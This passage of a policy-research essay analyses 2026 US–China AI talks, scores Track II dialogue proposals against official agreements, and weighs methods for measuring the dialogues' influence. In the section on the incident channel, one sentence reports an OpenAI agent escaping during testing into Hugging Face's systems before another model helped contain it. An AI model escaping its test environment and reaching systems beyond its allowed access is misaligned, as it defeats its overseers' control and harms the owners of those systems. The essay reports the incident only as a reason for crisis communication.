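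Xiao (2026) published a much longer list on 3 September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The list includes protected categories of critical infrastructure, voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. Xiao also proposed that the relevant agencies designate emergency contact points, which could later grow into a crisis mechanism. Xiao wrote that governments could show goodwill by working together on children's safety, jobs and education, and should avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. Xiao noted that experts were already discussing many of the technical questions at IDAIS and in Track II dialogues.

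Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology, took part in several Track II discussions in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer. On 18 September Sacks told NPR that the best thing the governments could do was to signal, at a high level, that they had to address AI safety, cyber risk and biological risk together.

### What the governments announced

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. Under it, the two countries would establish an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Separately, their militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication that is not specific to AI. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress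 in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, now foreign minister, added that the leaders had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

The results of the November meeting are harder to establish. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) emphasised their disagreement over regulation.

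Bessent gave the only detailed account of the military agreement, but he described it in two ways. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An AI system that picks targets for a single drone might break the broader rule but comply with the narrower one.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, published the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026). In it, Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. Neither government has published the military agreement in writing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out on 28 November that neither had explained how it would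 work.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Human control (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI always under human control, with no reference to the military |
| Guardrails (November) | Press reports of an agreement | Not mentioned |

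The September wordings come from the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are nearly identical apart from these details, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. China did not adopt "super intelligence", the term the White House said both leaders had accepted. In Yang and Wang's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese equivalent appears only in the summary of what Trump said.

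Xi's November remark on human control is poor evidence of a new Chinese position. He had used almost the same words in a July speech in Shanghai, and the phrase goes back to China's 2023 initiative and its 2021 ethical norms. Anything new that China accepted in Shenzhen appears only in the American account.

### The officials in charge

Dialogue participants can influence official talks only if their ideas reach the officials running them, and those officials changed between 2024 and 2026. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the state planning agency, according to Geopolitechs. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side.

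In 2026 economic officials took over the AI talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed trade and AI with Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry, four days later, called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

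This makes it less clear how the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could have influenced the negotiators. Its best-known members came from defence and foreign policy, and a retired colonel or a former vice foreign minister may not have contacts in a trade delegation. Their ideas could still have reached the negotiators indirectly, since Wang Yi attended the Shenzhen meeting with He, and the foreign ministry could have contributed to the Chinese position before the New York talks.

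Bessent had at least some contact with Track II organizers. In November he described the AI talks in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues. According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he told its members that a direct channel would let either government warn the other promptly of serious AI incidents. The governments had already agreed on the channel by then, so the speech is not evidence that the experts had advised him.

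### Scoring the proposals

The table groups similar proposals and compares them with what the governments had made public by early December 2026. "Partial" means that the governments took up the subject but not the specific measure proposed.

| Proposal | Who and when | Official outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication about AI incidents | Xiao, 12 May and 3 September | Channel agreed in September | Hit |
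| Emergency contact points in the relevant agencies | Xiao, 3 September | Channel agreed, but no agencies named | Partial |
| Cooperation against cyber and biological misuse by non-state actors | Hass and Edelman, 1 July; Xiao, 3 September | General agreement to prevent misuse, according to Wang Yi | Partial |
| High-level signal on shared risks | Sacks, 18 September | General statements on risk, without cyber or biology | Partial |
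| More nuclear powers in the human-control pledge | Sun, 11–12 May | None | Not yet |
| Working procedures and red lines for AI in nuclear command | Sun, 11–12 May | None | Not yet |
| Technical exchanges or a joint working group | Xiao, 12 May and 3 September | None | Not yet |
| Scenario exercises | Xiao, 12 May | None | Not yet |
| Shared terminology and risk categories | Xiao, 12 May and 3 September | None, and the governments use different names for the technology | Not yet |
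| Protected infrastructure and "negative lists" | Xiao, 3 September | None | Not yet |
| Work on jobs and other social effects | Sun, 11–12 May; Xiao, 3 September | None | Not yet |
| No new restrictions just before talks | Xiao, 3 September | US tightened chip rules on 16 November | Miss |
| An agreed agenda before the talks | Hass, 1 July | Preparations were private | Unknown |

Of 13 proposals, one was a clear match and three were partial matches. Counting each partial match as half a point gives a score of 2.5 out of the 12 proposals that outsiders can check, or about 21%. The score depends on how the proposals are grouped. For example, splitting the infrastructure and cyber proposals in two would lower it. The score could still rise if the governments adopt more of the list, since seven of the proposals are only a few months old and could take years to negotiate.

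The governments also did several things that no participant had publicly proposed in these months. They made the AI talks part of a trade negotiation, and the White House announced an agreement on what to call the technology. If Bessent's account is right, the presidents also extended the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations. Sun had suggested extending it too, but to more countries and in more operational detail.

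The military agreement is closer to the Brookings–Tsinghua group's 2020 position on human control of AI-enabled weapons. But crediting the dialogue with the Shenzhen agreement because of that similarity would mean choosing the matching proposal after the outcome was known. Governments had also been debating human control over weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, so the principle could have come from many other sources.

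### How much the hits are worth

The incident channel was easy to predict. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, and officials looking for a modest agreement on a dangerous technology naturally think of that precedent. Xiao and Cai made much the same recommendation within two days of each other. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, was also working on crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post on the institute's blog, reported that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the presidents met.

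Recent accidents gave both governments their own reasons to want a warning channel. Xiao describes an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped contain it. An official who read about that incident could have thought of the channel without help from a dialogue.

Xiao's September article came out only 17 days before the New York talks, when officials had probably settled most of their positions. The May proposal is better evidence of influence because it came more than four months before the agreement, giving officials time to take it up. But the announcement before the summit suggests that the initiative was American. If so, a Chinese expert could have influenced the agreement only by persuading Washington or by making Beijing more willing to accept Washington's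 offer. The second is plausible because Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not publicly set out its own agenda, and a government without a firm position may listen to its experts. There is no public evidence that Beijing did so here.

Suppose the governments had a 60% chance of announcing an incident channel without any dialogue and an 80% chance if the dialogues had influenced them. An announcement would then raise a 25% probability of influence to only 31%.

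The partial matches are even weaker evidence. Bessent had publicly made misuse by non-state actors a subject of the talks in May, before the Brookings participants recommended it in July and Xiao expanded on it in September. Xiao had also raised the danger on 12 May, but advisers to both governments voiced the concern that week, and each side could have reached it independently. Sacks asked for a high-level signal five days before Xi arrived. By then the two governments had already held AI talks in New York or were about to, and almost any statement on AI would have counted as a match.

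The proposal that clearly failed, Xiao's advice against new restrictions, is more revealing because following it would have required a concession from Washington. The Commerce Department instead tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The governments ignored this advice but accepted a proposal that required little of them, as they had with the scientists' demands at the AI summits. So far the results are about what one would expect if the participants were well-informed observers with little or no influence on the terms.

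### Proposals still to be checked

Researchers can now treat participants' remaining proposals as predictions and test them against the next official texts. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month, and neither government appears to have published any results. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

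The incident channel should provide the earliest test. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If the governments name contact points at specific agencies, Xiao's partial hit will become a full one, but this would be weak evidence of influence because any working channel needs a contact on each side. A regular technical working group or a joint scenario exercise would be better evidence, since officials could easily run a warning channel without either.

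Xiao's "negative list" of cyber activities may be harder to trace than it looks, because Chinese economic officials have long used the same term for lists of industries closed to investors. Trade negotiators are in charge of the AI talks, so the phrase could appear in an official text even if nobody involved had read Xiao's article.

Some published lists are unsuitable for this test because officials helped supply them. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cites conversations with core Track II participants and people involved in the Chinese negotiations, and gives three likely directions for the November round: common standards for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a wider framework that includes more countries. If the governments agree on reporting deadlines, the article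 may have predicted this correctly because a negotiator described the plan.

In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed another subject, the duties that developers must meet before they release a system. In September, Xiao had already included testing before release, so a later agreement on it would follow at least two published proposals. Sun's nuclear proposals were a Russian pledge of human control and a joint Chinese–American procedure for AI in nuclear command. Either would be a surprising result. If either appears, researchers could look for Sun's influence in drafts and briefing papers from after 11 May 2026.

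## Comparisons across many unofficial dialogues

The calculations so far have started from an invented 25% probability that a dialogue influenced a government. The record of earlier unofficial dialogues would give a better figure, but nobody knows how many there have been or how many changed a policy. In *Diplomacy Becomes Them*, a doctoral thesis that draws on ten years of involvement in such meetings, Christiansen (2019) concedes that there is "limited proof of direct, causative impact" on official efforts to resolve conflicts.

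The result depends heavily on the starting probability. In the invented ministry case, the drafter's memo raised a 25% probability to 87%, but it would raise a 5% probability only to 51%.

### The statistical evidence

The best-known statistical result comes from *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010), the first study to compare official and unofficial mediators across many conflicts. It counted states and international organisations as official mediators, and individuals and non-governmental groups as unofficial ones. It measured how effective the mediation was, not whether a government adopted an idea from unofficial talks.

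Böhmelt found that official mediation tended to work best, because official mediators have more leverage and resources. Official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and has funded AI dialogues, reports in *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* that the combination was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. If official mediation alone succeeded in 40% of disputes, the two together would succeed in 48%.

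Mediators do not choose conflicts at random, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model, which has two equations. In its simplest form:

mediation takes place if wγ + u > 0

outcome = xβ + e, observed only where mediation took place

w and x are the recorded features of a conflict, γ and β are their weights in the model, and u and e stand for everything unrecorded. Leaders who privately want peace may be more likely both to accept a mediator and to reach a settlement. In that case u and e are correlated, and the mediated conflicts would have gone better than the others even without a mediator. The model estimates this correlation and adjusts β for it.

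This corrects for the reasons some conflicts are mediated and others aren't. A comparison of official mediation alone with official and unofficial mediation combined also depends on why unofficial mediators join only some official efforts. Suppose official mediation succeeds in 60% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones, and unofficial talks don't change either rate.

| Type of mediation | Share of disputes that are easy | Success rate |
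|---|---|---|
| Official only | 50% | 40% |
| Official and unofficial, if organisers prefer easy disputes | 70% | 48% |
| Official and unofficial, if organisers prefer hard disputes | 30% | 32% |

If organisers prefer easy disputes, combining unofficial talks with official mediation looks 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone, even if the unofficial talks did nothing. If they prefer hard ones, useful talks can look harmful. For example, talks that multiplied the success rate by 1.2 would raise it from 32% to 38% in hard disputes, still below the 40% for official mediation alone.

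The figure of 1.2 could be biased in either direction. Founders Pledge points out that organisers may choose disputes in which they can show success, and that parties who are eager to settle may invite more kinds of mediator. But Bercovitch and Jackson found that mediation of all kinds tends to be used in complex, intense and long disputes, while governments settle simpler ones by direct negotiation. If unofficial mediators also take on disputes that everything else has failed to settle, the figure is too low.

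The figure is a poor guide to AI dialogues in any case, because a mediator tries to end a conflict between two parties, whereas the scientists at IDAIS want governments to adopt specific rules. The finding about leverage is easier to apply, because scientists cannot offer aid to a government or threaten it with sanctions.

### Comparisons of a few cases

Researchers call the movement of ideas and people from unofficial talks into official ones "transfer". Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The two parties were the same throughout, but water is a largely technical subject, while Jerusalem is one of the most contested in the conflict. Çuhadar found that the unofficial talks contributed to the negotiation process in some similar ways on both subjects. Israelis and Palestinians have never reached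 a final agreement on Jerusalem, so a researcher who looked only at signed texts would have missed any such contribution on that subject.

In a later study, *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton reported what practitioners of Israeli–Palestinian dialogue thought had and had not worked. Over about 15 years, grassroots meetings, most of which aimed to improve relationships rather than influence policy, had gradually replaced exchanges between senior figures. Practitioners also did little to plan how ideas would reach officials. A failure rate that included all these meetings would be too pessimistic for the AI dialogues, because their organisers do try to reach governments.

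Kaye's RAND study *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) compared dialogues on regional security in the Middle East and South Asia. Kaye concluded that the dialogues "rarely lead to dramatic policy shifts" but had changed the thinking of many civilian and military leaders. In the Middle East, ideas from unofficial dialogues influenced parts of the Israel–Jordan peace treaty, and Gulf governments officially discussed one group's proposal for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

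Kaye found more results in South Asia. India and Pakistan adopted several measures that experts had first discussed unofficially, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests and of military exercises. A proposal for a gas pipeline from Iran through Pakistan to India also moved into official talks.

Most of these examples show only that the unofficial discussion came first, which passes a hoop test. The link is clearer in one example, where Indian policymakers who had attended unofficial workshops reworked foreign experts' ideas into their own proposal for a body to monitor agreements between India and Pakistan. They could have learned of the ideas elsewhere, but their attendance shows one way the ideas could have reached them.

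Research on East Asia is less encouraging. David Capie's *When does track two matter?* (2010) examined two of the region's most praised networks of policy institutes, ASEAN-ISIS and the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific. Capie drew on interviews, documents and observation of the networks, and found little evidence that they had much influence. Rüland (2002) had credited Asian dialogues with helping to shape a shared security identity, but warned that they were far from a panacea. Both could be right, because experts can come to see their region differently without changing what its governments do.

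These studies suggest starting with a probability well below 25% for the claim that a dialogue changed a government's position on a major question. Five to 10% would fit Kaye's "rarely", though that is a judgement, not a measurement. The probability should be higher for easily implemented measures that reduce the risk of accidents, because they make up most of the South Asian successes. The Lima statement and the 2026 incident channel are both such measures. But governments are also more likely to adopt easily implemented measures without help from experts.

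The best-known AI dialogues may also be more likely than the average dialogue to influence policy, because their members are unusually eminent and well connected. Researchers could reasonably raise the starting figure for this reason, as long as they do not count the same connections again as evidence of influence.

### Conditions that seem to help

The studies broadly agree that participants need access to officials. Kaye found that many participants had little influence on policymakers, and that South Asia had only informal contacts for passing ideas to governments. One Pakistani general who had attended several dialogues later became ambassador to the United States, which gave the ideas a better chance. Founders Pledge advises against funding dialogues that have no connection to policymaking.

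Christiansen argues, however, that organisers close to governments tend to produce less original ideas because they avoid upsetting the officials they depend on. The political scientist Herman Kraft called this the "autonomy dilemma" in work on Southeast Asia. If they are right, governments will adopt many proposals from well-connected dialogues partly because officials were already close to accepting them, so the dialogue with the highest adoption rate might have made the least difference.

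Kaye found that ideas from unofficial dialogues spread more easily when official peace talks were making progress, so these channels were hardest to use when they were most needed. The Pugwash scientists also did best when Soviet leaders already wanted an agreement.

A dialogue is more likely to influence a government at a favourable moment, but its influence is harder to prove because the government is also more likely to act by itself. Suppose that in a favourable year a government has a 60% chance of adopting a measure with a dialogue and 50% without one, and that in an unfavourable year the chances are 5% and 1%. Nearly all the adoptions would come in favourable years, but five-sixths of those would have happened without the dialogue, compared with one-fifth of those in unfavourable years. An AI proposal that a government adopted during a freeze in relations would therefore be much better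 evidence of a dialogue's influence than one it adopted just before a summit.

Kaye adds that local experts must see an idea as serving their interests and adapt it to their circumstances. Many South Asians distrusted military confidence-building measures because they seemed like a foreign import. If the same applies in China, ideas that Chinese experts restate in their own terms would be more likely to be adopted, but these are also the hardest to find by comparing texts.

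These conditions are plausible, but Çuhadar and Dayton warned that practitioners' beliefs about what helps transfer "have yet to be validated". Agreement among studies is weaker support than it looks, because many rely on the same kind of witness. A Princeton University group interviewed 80 organisers and participants for a report on the Middle East, and Founders Pledge interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers. If practitioners learn from each other that access is essential, researchers will keep hearing it whether or not it is true. Participants are more persuasive when they describe failure, as the Israeli participants did when they told de Vries and Maoz (*Tracking for peace*, 2013) about the obstacles that limited their political influence.

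### Outputs and effects

Organisers can easily count their outputs, such as meetings, participants and publications. Effects, or counterfactual influence, are much harder to measure.

| What an evaluator might record | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings and participants | About 100 events and 750 participants in the Middle East in the 1990s | Whether anyone changed their mind |
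| Contact with officials | IDAIS scientists presenting their red lines in Beijing | Whether the officials did anything about them |
| Changed thinking among participants | Middle Eastern security experts using a common vocabulary | Whether it reached policy |
| Official adoption | India and Pakistan giving notice of missile tests | Whether they would have done so anyway |
| More adoption than for similar outside proposals | No known study of AI dialogues | How similar the outside proposals really were |

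Kaye divides the path from outputs to effects into three stages. In socialisation, a small group of influential people learn new ideas. In filtering, the ideas spread to the media, parliaments and the public. In policy adjustment, governments change what they do. Filtering was often the weakest stage, particularly in the Middle East, where participants feared the reaction to cooperation with Israel. An evaluator can use the stages to find where a dialogue's ideas stopped, but success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Soviet scientists reached their leaders with very little public debate, so some dialogues can skip filtering.

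Founders Pledge wrote its framework for people deciding whether to fund a dialogue. The framework describes seven ways a dialogue might help, including exchanging information, solving technical problems that diplomats have no time for, training future officials and passing messages in a crisis. Founders Pledge advises funders to ask whether the subject is important, whether the organisers can attract influential people, and whether they have a plan for briefing governments. A dialogue could meet all three criteria without having any effect. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz, 2023), a study of the wars in Yemen and Syria, includes a framework for planning transfer from unofficial to official talks and assessing it afterwards, and an appendix on how hard transfer is to track.

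Funders sometimes claim more than their own research supports. Founders Pledge acknowledged that it had only partly validated its account of how dialogues work. Yet its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) invited donors to help expand "proven backchannel diplomacy initiatives".

Evaluators who look only at official texts can miss effects too. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials feared an imminent US attack and said so through unofficial dialogues. Their concerns reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. If this anonymous account is right, the dialogues helped calm a dangerous situation without changing either government's policy.

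### The case for studying famous successes

Some philanthropists accept that most dialogues will fail. Erik Byrenius, a donor whom Founders Pledge quotes, compares this kind of giving to venture investing, in which "a few successes can change the world". If a handful of dialogues produce nearly all the benefit, it makes sense to study those closely, because the average dialogue is a poor guide to what the best can achieve.

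The argument works only if researchers also know roughly how many dialogues failed. Suppose 50 dialogues cost $1 million each, enough for three to ten sessions at Founders Pledge's usual $100,000 to $300,000 a session. If 49 achieve nothing and one produces an agreement worth $100 million, the average benefit is $2 million, twice the cost. If there were really 500 dialogues and still only one success, the average would fall to $200,000, but a history of the successful dialogue would be the same.

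The value also depends on whether the dialogue caused the agreement. If there is a 30% chance that the agreement would not have happened without it, the average benefit across the 50 dialogues falls from $2 million to $600,000, which is less than the cost. Founders Pledge names Pugwash, the Israeli–Palestinian workshops that preceded the Oslo Accords and the US–Iran talks that preceded the 2015 nuclear deal as examples of dialogues that led to official negotiations. It admits that self-promotion makes some such claims hard to judge.

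Studying only successes can also give a false impression of what causes them. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (2007) compares five successful cases. Such a comparison can show in detail how unofficial and official efforts fitted together, but not how often the same combination failed. Suppose 90 of 100 dialogues have good access to officials and 5 succeed. Even if access makes no difference, there is a 58% chance that all five successes had it. Guest and colleagues based much of their advice to organisers of AI dialogues on comparable past events. They listed the cases they left out as well as those they chose, so readers can at least look for this bias.

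### A dataset for AI dialogues

Researchers could begin to measure the failure rate for AI by recording four things.

- **Every dialogue, including those that published nothing.** Funders' records would help to find the quiet ones. Founders Pledge, for example, lists a €115,000 grant for a US–China session on AI and biological risks, as well as $100,000 for the Brookings dialogue.
- **Every proposal, with its exact wording and date.** Groups that meet in private could deposit dated lists with an archive and release them after some years.
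- **Similar proposals from people outside the dialogues.** Each should match a dialogue proposal in subject, date, precision and the burden it would place on governments. Cai Cuihong's recommendation of an incident channel in May 2026, two days after Xiao Qian's, is a good match.
- **Official adoption after fixed periods, such as one, three and five years.** Researchers would also record the first official appearance of each idea, so that no dialogue got credit for something a government had already accepted.

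Two people would score each proposal without knowing who had made it. Researchers would then compare the two adoption rates, which is a better measure than simple preference attainment. They would need to keep the records open for years, because IDAIS is only three years old and policy work can take longer than that to succeed. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, many of the claimed successes of policy philanthropy were long-term, and some took ten years or more.

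The main weakness would be the small number of proposals. The 14 IDAIS demands compared with the summit texts and the 13 proposals from 2026 come to 27. If governments adopted 6 of 30 dialogue proposals and 3 of 30 matched proposals, the dialogues' adoption rate would be twice as high, at 20% against 10%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 percentage points in favour of the matched proposals to 28 in favour of the dialogues. Researchers would need about 200 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points between these rates.

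They would need more proposals, because proposals from the same meeting tend to succeed or fail together. A change of president or a summit host with other priorities can make a whole list fail. The usual correction divides the number of proposals by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number from each meeting and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten proposals per meeting and a correlation of 0.1, 200 proposals provide only as much information as 105 independent ones.

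A small dataset could still reveal a very large effect. If governments adopted 15 of 30 dialogue proposals but only 3 of the 30 matched proposals, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also use the dataset to choose cases to investigate in detail, starting with any burdensome proposal that a government adopted after a dialogue and that nobody outside the dialogue had suggested.
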